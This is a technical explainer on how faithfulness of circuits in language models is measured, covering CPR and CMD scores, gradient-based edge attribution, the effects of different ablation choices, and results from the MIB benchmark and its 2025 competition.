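For example, suppose the hypothesis is that some heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. Swapping their outputs between any two sentences where that name first appears in the same place should then leave the model's output unchanged, even if the names differ. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and the swap had very little effect.

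Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test than faithfulness because it can refute a detailed hypothesis. But the result depends on how specific the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that no two inputs are equivalent permits no replacements, so it passes automatically and explains nothing. Scores from causal scrubbing are therefore difficult to compare unless the hypotheses are equally specific.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

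Most methods for finding circuits give every edge an importance score, and the researcher keeps the edges above some threshold. Changing the threshold changes the size of the circuit and its faithfulness, so a comparison at one size may depend on where someone happened to set it. Mueller and colleagues instead measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and use the whole curve. If *C*ₖ is the circuit with a proportion *k* of the model's edges, their two scores are

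CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k* and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and the best value is 0. The trapezoid rule approximates both areas by averaging each pair of neighbouring values, multiplying each average by the distance between the two sizes, and adding up the results.

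Here are two invented methods, measured at five sizes:

| Size *k* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* for method A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| *f* for method B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.96. Its faithfulness differs from 1 by 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0 at the five sizes, so CMD is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

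Method A scores better on CPR and method B on CMD, mainly because A's value of 1.2 raises its CPR but counts as an error in CMD. CPR is better for finding out whether a method identifies the components that help the model do the task, while CMD is better for finding out whether its circuits behave like the full model, including the components that work against the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both purposes, and sometimes searched for circuits with one in mind but evaluated them with the other. CPR also has no upper limit. In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one baseline method scored 3.20 on IOI in Gemma 2, so its average *f* was more than three times the full model's.

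To compare different kinds of circuit, Mueller and colleagues convert each one to a count of edges. A component counts as all its outgoing edges, and an eighth of its output dimensions counts as an eighth of each of those edges. Circuits built from whole components therefore have high edge counts, because each component adds many edges that the task may not need.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, although researchers usually want small ones. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges account for 80% of the range, and those with less than 1% account for only 1%. In the example, B is ahead at the smallest non-zero size, but this hardly raises its CPR.

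*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that CMD can penalise a method for ranking components correctly. Suppose four components independently add +3, +3, +2 and −4 to the logit difference, and the fully ablated model scores 0. A method that correctly ranks them by the size of their effect picks the −4 first, and as its circuit grows, *f* goes from −1 to −0.25, 0.5 and 1. A method that wrongly puts the −4 last gets 0.75, 1.5, 2 and 1. Its average distance from 1 is 0.44, which is better than the correct ranking's 0.94. The objection is valid if CMD is supposed to measure how well a method ranks components, but weaker if CMD is supposed to measure circuits, because a component that opposes the answer does not, by itself, explain well how the model reaches it.

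### Estimating the importance of every edge

Activation patching needs a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. ACDC is slow for the same reason. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once using gradients. The gradient of *m* with respect to an activation is the rate at which *m* changes when the activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives it for every activation in the network. If *a*ₑ is the activation that edge *e* carries, *x* is the original prompt and *x*′ is the counterfactual, then

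importance of *e* ≈ (*a*ₑ(*x*) − *a*ₑ(*x*′)) · ∂*m*/∂*a*ₑ.

EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Its estimate is accurate if *m* changes linearly with the activation, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the activation is a single number, and *m* has a slope of 4 until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching it lowers *m* by 4. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. Using the gradient at 0 instead would give an estimated drop of 8.

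EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts, usually five. If the activation rises steadily from 0 to 2, the gradients at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 are 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0. Their average is 2.4, which is multiplied by the change of 2 to give an estimate of 4.8. Using more points would bring the estimate closer to the true value of 4 but would take more computation. The most common version blends the two prompts' input vectors, so the points in between don't correspond to any actual sentence.

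The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and measures the circuit's faithfulness with a real ablation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* follows this procedure in four models, adding edges until faithfulness reaches 85%.

EAP-IG's choice of edges can change when a researcher draws a new batch of prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues addressed this by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful. Neither method accounts for interactions between edges, because both score each edge as if it were the only one removed. Removing several components together can have a very different effect from removing each alone, as the backup name movers show.

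Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that counting how many parts of a known circuit a circuit-finding method recovers can be a seriously misleading way to test the method. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manually found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On "greater-than", which also has a manually found circuit, the equivalent figure was 51%. On subject-verb agreement, an EAP circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the EAP circuit lacked one crucial edge, from the model's input to the first MLP layer.

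Overlap with a reference circuit counts every edge equally, even one the task fails without. The reference circuit may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues' circuit lists only attention heads, so a method could match it perfectly and still leave out MLP layers that the task needs. Scoring by faithfulness avoids both problems because it tests whether the selected parts work together and doesn't need a reference circuit.

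But a wrong circuit can also score higher on faithfulness than the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits reference circuits to make alternatives of equal size, then compares each circuit's faithfulness with how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on held-out data. Some alternatives had higher faithfulness scores than a reference circuit whose mechanism was known, although they reproduced substantially less of the behaviour. The paper attributes these reversals to the intervention used in scoring. They occurred even when the replacement activations came from other prompts, which researchers often consider safer than using zeros or averages.

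## How the choice of intervention changes the score

To score a circuit, a researcher runs it inside a model whose other parts have stopped working normally. There are many ways to disable those parts, and the score depends on which one the researcher picks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices change the scores of three published circuits. They list six decisions:

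1. how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
2. whether to ablate nodes (whole components), edges, or complete paths from input to output
3. which values to insert
4. whether to intervene at every token position or only at some
5. whether to remove information from a run on the original prompt or restore it in a run on the counterfactual
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

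No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made all six decisions in the same way.

### Replacement values

Suppose a component produces a single number on IOI sentences: 6 if the repeated name comes first and 4 if it comes second. Later components get the position of the repeated name from the difference between 6 and 4. They may also rely on the average of 5, which is the same for every prompt, as a sign that a name should come next. On a prompt where the component would normally produce 6, the common ablations do the following:

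| Ablation | Value inserted | What the model loses | How the value can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The position and the constant part | No prompt produces anything near 0 |
| Mean | 5 | The position | No prompt produces 5 |
| Resampling from a random prompt | 4 or 6 | The position, on average | 4 contradicts other components that still carry the true position |
| Counterfactual prompt | 4 | The true position | The contradiction occurs every time |

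Zero ablation assumes that 0 is a neutral value, but nothing in training makes it so. Mean ablation and resampling keep whatever is constant across the prompts, so they can isolate a narrow task from general language processing, but both have drawbacks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that mean ablation can put the model in unfamiliar states, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model needs. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because it gave much more complete circuits than activation patching, and concedes that the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

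Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model's performance. The replacement deletes information that later components use, and only this effect measures how much the model depends on the component. The replacement can also "spoof" later components by giving them false information. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may receive contradictory information of a kind that was absent from training.

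To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant *a* that minimises

E[*L*(*M*ₐ(*x*), *M*(*x*))],

where *M*(*x*) is the full model's output, *M*ₐ(*x*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. Zero, mean and random resampling can't do less damage than this. The expected damage from a random replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt is an average of the damage from different constants, and no constant does better than the best one. Any extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

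For the median component on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablation with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the other three methods would then be spoofing. The ratios may be less extreme for the components that matter most, because the median component probably does little for IOI and has little information to delete.

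Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also closer to the ranking from counterfactual prompts (a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation), and it doesn't require anyone to design those prompts. But researchers have to train the constants, and the details of the training matter. There are already two versions of optimal ablation. Li and Janson train the constants to preserve the full model's predictions, while Mueller and colleagues start from the mean and train for up to 1,000 steps to predict the text of the task.

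### Signs of disturbance inside the model

Zhang and Nanda measured how corrupting a prompt changes the attention of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. On ordinary IOI sentences, these heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" as they had to "Mary". When the researchers added random noise to the vector for the second "John", the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

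Restoring the original outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name mover heads, recovered all of the logit difference on the swapped prompts (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half on the noisy ones (0.49). The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information about names.

Noise can also change where a behaviour appears to happen. Earlier research used noise to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL, such as knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to a group of early and middle MLP layers. The measured effect at those layers had a peak two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are illusions, but they recommend swapping tokens where possible because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

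They also found that the results depend on which token is changed. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique. They advise against using the probability of the correct answer as the score. After the swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head that pushed against it could barely lower it further, and they missed one of the two such heads. They call their evidence about noise tentative and tested no model above 6 billion parameters.

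### The bottom of the scale

The replacement values also determine which logit difference scores 0. In the earlier example, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 in a model with 4 scored 0.8, because swapped names took the emptied model to −4. If the replacements are instead averages over sentences with unrelated names, the emptied model's logit difference may be 0, in which case the same circuit scores 0.6. The choice matters even more for a bad circuit. One that gives both names equal logits scores 0.5 with swapped names and 0 with unrelated ones.

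This example holds the circuit's own 2.4 fixed, although a different replacement would usually change that too. The fully ablated model's accuracy and the circuit's accuracy both changed when Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With everything resampled from a prompt about someone who plays another sport, it was never right. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling but did far better with mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original finding, which was only about where in the model the recall happens.

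### Nodes, edges and token positions

Ablating a node changes the input to every later component that uses its output, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another. Ablating complete paths is even more precise but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The IOI circuit specifies edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. When the test used edges and the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%, which is worrying because this version of the test matches the original hypothesis most closely. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores were also higher when the mean was taken over more prompts, and for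 sentences in which the repeated name came first. With other choices, the well-known score of 87% could have been above 100% or below 0%, and the discoverers might have trusted the circuit less or included different edges.

The direction of these effects varies too much to correct for. Ablating at every token position lowered the IOI scores. But for a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model, Miller and colleagues got low scores when they kept only the specified positions, apparently because the circuit also matters at other positions. Edge ablation doesn't always give higher scores either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, models with at least 410 million parameters kept 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation of whole source components, but at most 0.5% under zero ablation of edges.

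Researchers also exempt some token positions from ablation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) replaces the outputs of heads outside its circuits with their averages over 500 examples, except at tokens it treats as essential, such as the object, the box and the last word of the prompt. Heads outside the circuit can therefore still contribute at the positions that hold task-relevant information. This may be reasonable for a circuit defined by position, but it is an easier test than ablating those heads everywhere.

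### Removing the outside or restoring the inside

A researcher can start with either prompt and intervene on either side of the circuit's boundary, which gives four tests:

| Starting prompt | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Original | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Performance survives |
| Counterfactual | Restore the circuit's original activations | Performance returns |
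| Counterfactual | Restore everything outside the circuit | Performance stays poor |

Researchers report faithfulness as either the performance a model keeps when they ablate every edge outside a circuit or the performance it regains when they restore the circuit during a counterfactual run. Only the ablation tests whether the circuit is enough by itself. During restoration, the rest of the model still works, so the restored signal can reach the output through connections outside the circuit, which the ablation would block.

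Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show that zeroing and patching can rank sets of attention heads differently. They varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and looked for the heads in Pythia-410M that shifted the model's preference between two answer words. For one ordering of the symbols, a set of 12 heads scored 0.655 for removing the shift when zeroed and 0.759 for reproducing it when patched, where 1 is the best score. Another set of 12 scored 0.704 when zeroed and 0.648 when patched.

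*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar conflict in Llama-3B. Under zero ablation, a different set of heads had the highest faithfulness in several languages, yet removing those heads did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model had redundant heads or that zeroing the other heads had removed some interference, and a high faithfulness score doesn't rule out either explanation.

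### How the ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until someone chooses the ablation. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so its mechanism isn't in doubt. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string of the same length.

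Resampling replaces the edge's position information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding methods that relied on resampling, but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

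For IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that lead the model to output a name at all, while a circuit tested with mean ablation over IOI-like sentences needs only the components that choose which name. Both are legitimate to study, but a report of "the IOI circuit" is incomplete unless it specifies which of the two it means.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

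Unstable scores would matter less if better circuits still scored higher than worse ones. Chuqin Geng and colleagues tested whether they do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using 14 tasks. Four tasks had circuits that researchers had identified in trained language models: IOI, greater-than (completing a range of years with a later year), Python documentation and acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms.

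Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. They measured each circuit in two ways:

- Validation faithfulness is the negative KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. They calculated it separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- Held-out behaviour is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. For greater-than, they counted how often the circuit gave a later year.

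A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with worse held-out behaviour has the higher faithfulness score. The first test used edited versions of each known circuit, to separate the score from any circuit-finding method. Each edit replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit's components with components from outside it. Under resampling, the misranking rate for pairs of these edited circuits was 4.4% to 7.8% on the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench.

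On the greater-than task, resampling misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs and zero ablation misranked 53.4%, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often than the other, on average. But when Geng and colleagues compared the original IOI circuit with its edited versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of the pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

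They then ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each task. EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC work as described above, and Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The results for the four language-model tasks were:

| Method | Misranked under resampling | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation | Average loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.82 points |
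| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 1.96 points |

The last column gives the average difference in held-out behaviour within the misranked pairs. Replacing KL divergence with a logit or probability difference gave similar rates under resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive input from outside it, and the replacement values may affect two circuits differently. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values in both circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair. If a selection corrected the ranking, they checked it on new prompts. This worked for 96 pairs. For 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough,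 typically the signals into a single component.

### How much the misranking result proves

The held-out measure always uses resampling, which gives resampled faithfulness an advantage over the other versions. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on greater-than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known, provide better evidence against zero ablation. In one of them, 71.7% of the edited circuits scored higher under zero ablation than the actual mechanism did, although these circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

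Answer agreement and KL divergence also measure different things. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence is below 0.001 for the first circuit, which changes the answer, and about 1.57 for the second, which keeps it. KL divergence would therefore rank the first circuit higher, and for many purposes that would be right. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can differ, but point out that all three of their scores sometimes rank the same worse circuit higher. That doesn't settle the matter, because their logit and probability scores increase with the margin for the correct answer rather than with closeness to the model.

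The losses under resampling are also small. The test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations each, so on IOI a difference of one point is three runs out of 300. Many of the pairs counted in the 13.2% to 24.4% have scores so close that new test prompts could reverse their order. For the edited circuits, too, only 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling on the language-model tasks led to a loss of five points or more, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 under zero ablation.

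The restoration experiment supports the proposed cause, but less strongly than 96 out of 100 suggests. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some corrections would occur even if restoring signals merely shuffled the rankings. Checking a correction on new prompts shows that it wasn't a fluke of the original prompts, but doesn't show that restoring signals generally improves a ranking. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

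There is strong evidence against using zero ablation to choose between circuits. The evidence against resampling is weaker, but it does show that a slightly higher faithfulness score under resampling is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size.

### One intervention or several

If everyone used the same intervention, scores would at least be comparable, as BLEU scores became when researchers used the same settings. Counterfactual prompts are the best candidate, given the evidence from Zhang and Nanda and from Li and Janson. But they usually have to match the original prompt token by token, and somebody has to design them for each task. For broad behaviours, such as writing a coherent paragraph, there may be no suitable counterfactual prompts. Mean ablation is easier to apply to a new task, and Arora and colleagues use it in all their circuit evaluations, including those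 of edges. A single standard would also encourage researchers to develop methods that do well with its replacement values, and Geng and colleagues' results suggest that the circuits these methods find may do worse by other measures.

The alternative is to report results under several interventions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed circuits of heads and MLP layers and found that this often harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's own. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so the result probably doesn't depend on using zeros. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a finding that did not hold across interventions. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them, and the advantage was statistically significant in every model. It was not significant in any model under mean ablation,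 and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

Ranking circuits by several scores is harder than ranking them by one, because someone must decide what to do when the scores disagree. Researchers could also emphasise whichever score favours their circuit. A disagreement does not always count against a circuit, because zero ablation may have broken the model.

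A competition needs one intervention, fixed in advance, so that all entries are tested the same way. A claim about how a model works should also hold under at least one other reasonable intervention, or the researcher should explain why it doesn't. In both cases, researchers should report their settings in a record like the one SacreBLEU prints, covering all six of Miller and colleagues' decisions and the prompts that supplied the replacement values. Reporting only "mean ablation" isn't enough, because the IOI score changed with the number of prompts in the mean.

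## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its first open competition

Mueller and colleagues built MIB so that researchers could compare new circuit-finding methods with older ones on the same tasks, models and metrics. MIB scores the methods themselves, whereas most earlier tests scored one circuit at a time.

MIB has two tracks, each with its own public leaderboard. The circuit track tests methods for finding the connections that carry out a task. The causal-variable track tests methods for locating where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum. Mueller and colleagues separated the two problems to make evaluation cleaner but acknowledge that they affect each other, since a method might find better circuits if it first split MLP layers into meaningful features.

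### Tasks, models and prompts

Both tracks use four tasks. The circuit track covers these combinations:

| Task | Example | Models | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | All four | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama-3.1 | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered colours | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 50 |
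| ARC, school science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four lettered answers | Easy set: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1; Challenge set: Llama-3.1 | 1,188 easy, 586 challenge |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because many researchers had studied them, and the multiple-choice tasks because few or no researchers had. If everyone works on the same few tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks. The causal-variable track adds RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities.

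The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark concentrates on the 11 combinations of model and task where the model is at least 75% accurate, since there is little point in explaining how a model does a task it can't do. GPT-2 small qualifies only for IOI, and gets 6% on MCQA. Llama-3.1 is borderline on IOI. It completes only 71% of the sentences correctly when it can produce any word, but it always ranks the correct name above the other, which is closer to what the logit difference measures.

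Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts. For IOI circuits, MIB uses the usual name swap, replacing the second "John" with "Mary". For arithmetic, it changes the numbers, so "The sum of 27 and 64 is" might become "The sum of 42 and 29 is". The scoring program always ablates with activations from the counterfactual prompt, so entrants can't raise their scores by choosing an easier ablation.

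Each task has training prompts for finding circuits, validation prompts for tuning the method, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set for the leaderboard. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues divided the sentence templates, names, objects and places among these four sets without overlap.

### How the benchmark scores a circuit method

An entry goes through four steps:

1. The entrants use the training prompts to give every edge in the model an importance score.
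2. They upload these scores, or nine circuits containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges.
3. The scoring program runs each circuit on the private prompts, ablates everything outside it and calculates its faithfulness. The full model supplies a tenth point, with a faithfulness of 1 by definition.
4. The program combines the ten values into CPR, which rewards circuits that do the task well, and CMD, which penalises any difference from the full model.

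For their own results, Mueller and colleagues built two series of circuits from the same edge scores. For CPR they kept the edges with the highest scores, so edges that work against the correct answer were added last. For CMD they kept the edges with the largest absolute scores, whether they helped or hindered. This is why the usual version of EAP-IG (called EAP-IG-inputs in MIB) can have both a CPR of 1.89 and a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 small on the private IOI set. If both came from the same circuits, a CPR of 1.89 would require a CMD of at least 0.89, because CPR is the average faithfulness and CMD is its average distance from 1.

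Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. The 50% circuit determines 40% of the result, and the 20% circuit another 20%. The full model accounts for 25%, although its value never changes.

These weights make the scores easier to interpret. A method whose nine circuits all recover nothing still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the curve ends with the full model. Random circuits get exactly these scores on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method whose circuits recover nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, but match the model perfectly with 5% or more, would get a CMD of about 0.03, which is as good as EAP-IG-inputs. A CMD close to 0 therefore doesn't show that a method can find the small circuits a person might hope to understand.

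### Results in the original paper

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. Two other methods had similar CMD scores but needed more time or memory. EAP-IG-activations takes longer because it blends the two prompts' activations separately at each layer. Uniform gradient sampling, a method from Li and Janson, learns which edges to keep, but on the larger models it needs more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has. Its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.97, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs on the same public test. A score near 1 is expected from a method designed to preserve the model's behaviour, because a perfect copy of the model has a CPR of 1.

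Exact activation patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, gave inconsistent results. It had the best scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, but a CMD of 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest they used too few prompts because exact patching is slow, and also point out that the method tests each edge alone. The second explanation can't account for the difference by itself, because EAP-IG also scores each edge alone.

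The ablation used to find a circuit made a large difference to the circuit's score. For GPT-2 small on IOI, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected methods that search with counterfactual prompts to do better, because MIB also uses them to score the circuits. The result is a good reason to use counterfactual prompts in an MIB entry, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting circuits describe the model better, because different ablations often disagree about which circuit is best.

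Methods that score individual dimensions of a component's output mostly did badly, probably because each included dimension counts as part of many edges. CPR on MCQA was an exception, where a version with integrated gradients scored 1.71 in Gemma-2 and 1.87 in Llama-3.1, compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

### Entries in the 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language-processing networks, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues received eight circuit methods from three teams. One team entered two methods in the causal-variable track.

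One circuit team combined existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, expected different methods to be biased towards different components, so that a combination would be more reliable. They tried three versions:

- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Taking the highest score instead would be like keeping any edge that one of the methods selects, and taking the lowest would be like keeping only edges that they all select. The average worked best.
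- The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns how much of each edge to keep. Edge pruning gives every edge a value between 0 and 1, which doesn't show whether the edge helps or opposes the correct answer. The team recovered that information from the original EAP-IG score or from an extra gradient calculation.
- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from edge pruning with the three scores in the parallel ensemble.

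A second team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, changed how edges are selected after they are scored. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. The team therefore recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This filter would remove an edge that scored 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 on four resamples, but keep one that scored 0.1 every time.

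Nikankin's team then reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. With a share of 60%, for example, a circuit of 100 edges would have 60 chosen for helping the correct answer and 40 for having a large effect in either direction. Finally, they replaced a greedy search, which adds edges one by one, with integer linear programming, which includes or excludes each edge by solving a single optimisation problem.

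The third team scored complete paths from the input to the output. Patching an edge affects every path that runs through it. The team's method, Isolating Path Effects, instead changes the signals passed along a single path to remove only that path's contribution or replace it with its value from the counterfactual prompt.

### Results on the private test sets

The private scores on IOI for the two smallest models were:

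| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Integer programming | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
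| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR in both models. Arad and colleagues compare its score of 2.43 with 1.85 for the older EAP-IG-inputs, but the 1.85 is from the public test set. EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.89 on the private set, so the improvement is still large. The hybrid led exact edge patching by only 0.04 in GPT-2 small, though it did far better in Qwen-2.5.

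This was progress in finding edges that help a model name the right person, but not in matching the model, which would itself have a CPR of 1. The best CMD among the entries for GPT-2 small was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.01 for exact patching.

The results also only partly support the idea that averaging removes the biases of different methods. Entrants had to cover IOI in GPT-2 small and both IOI and MCQA in Qwen-2.5. In Mondorf and colleagues' own table, the parallel ensemble's average CPR across these three tests was 1.59, the same as that of EAP-IG-inputs. It scored higher than EAP-IG-inputs on both IOI tests but lower on MCQA (0.79 compared with 1.15). The sequential ensemble averaged 1.75 and the hybrid 1.83, so most of the gain seems to have come from edge pruning. The hybrid's average CMD was 0.03, no better than EAP-IG-inputs.

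The integer-programming entry covered nine of the 11 combinations, far more than any other, and had a CMD of 0.08 or less on eight of them. On the ninth, MCQA in Llama-3.1, it scored 0.45, while plain EAP scored 0.09 on the public test set and 0.12 on the private one. One bad circuit could account for most of the 0.45, because the 50% circuit has so much weight that a faithfulness of 0 or 2 instead of 1 would alone add 0.40 to CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the score.

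### How well MIB separates good methods from better ones

On several tasks, methods have almost no room left to improve their CMD. On the public test sets, EAP-IG-inputs already scored 0.01 on IOI in Llama-3.1 and 0.00 on arithmetic. GLUE had the same problem, but MIB could partly fix it by changing how much each circuit size counts. If all nine sizes counted equally, for example, methods would have to find good small circuits to get a CMD near 0. Methods can also still improve on harder questions, such as the ARC Challenge set, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.22.

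Small differences may also be noise. The private MCQA set has only 50 prompts, and on it the hybrid ensemble scored 1.19 on CPR in Qwen-2.5, against 1.15 for EAP-IG-inputs. The 1.15 is itself uncertain, because Mueller and colleagues list 1.61 for the same method on the same set. They list 1.16 on the public set, so 1.61 may be a misprint, but if it is correct, the hybrid did much worse than the baseline. Mondorf and colleagues reported that they couldn't precisely reproduce the baseline scores on the public test set, and warned readers to treat their own public scores with caution.

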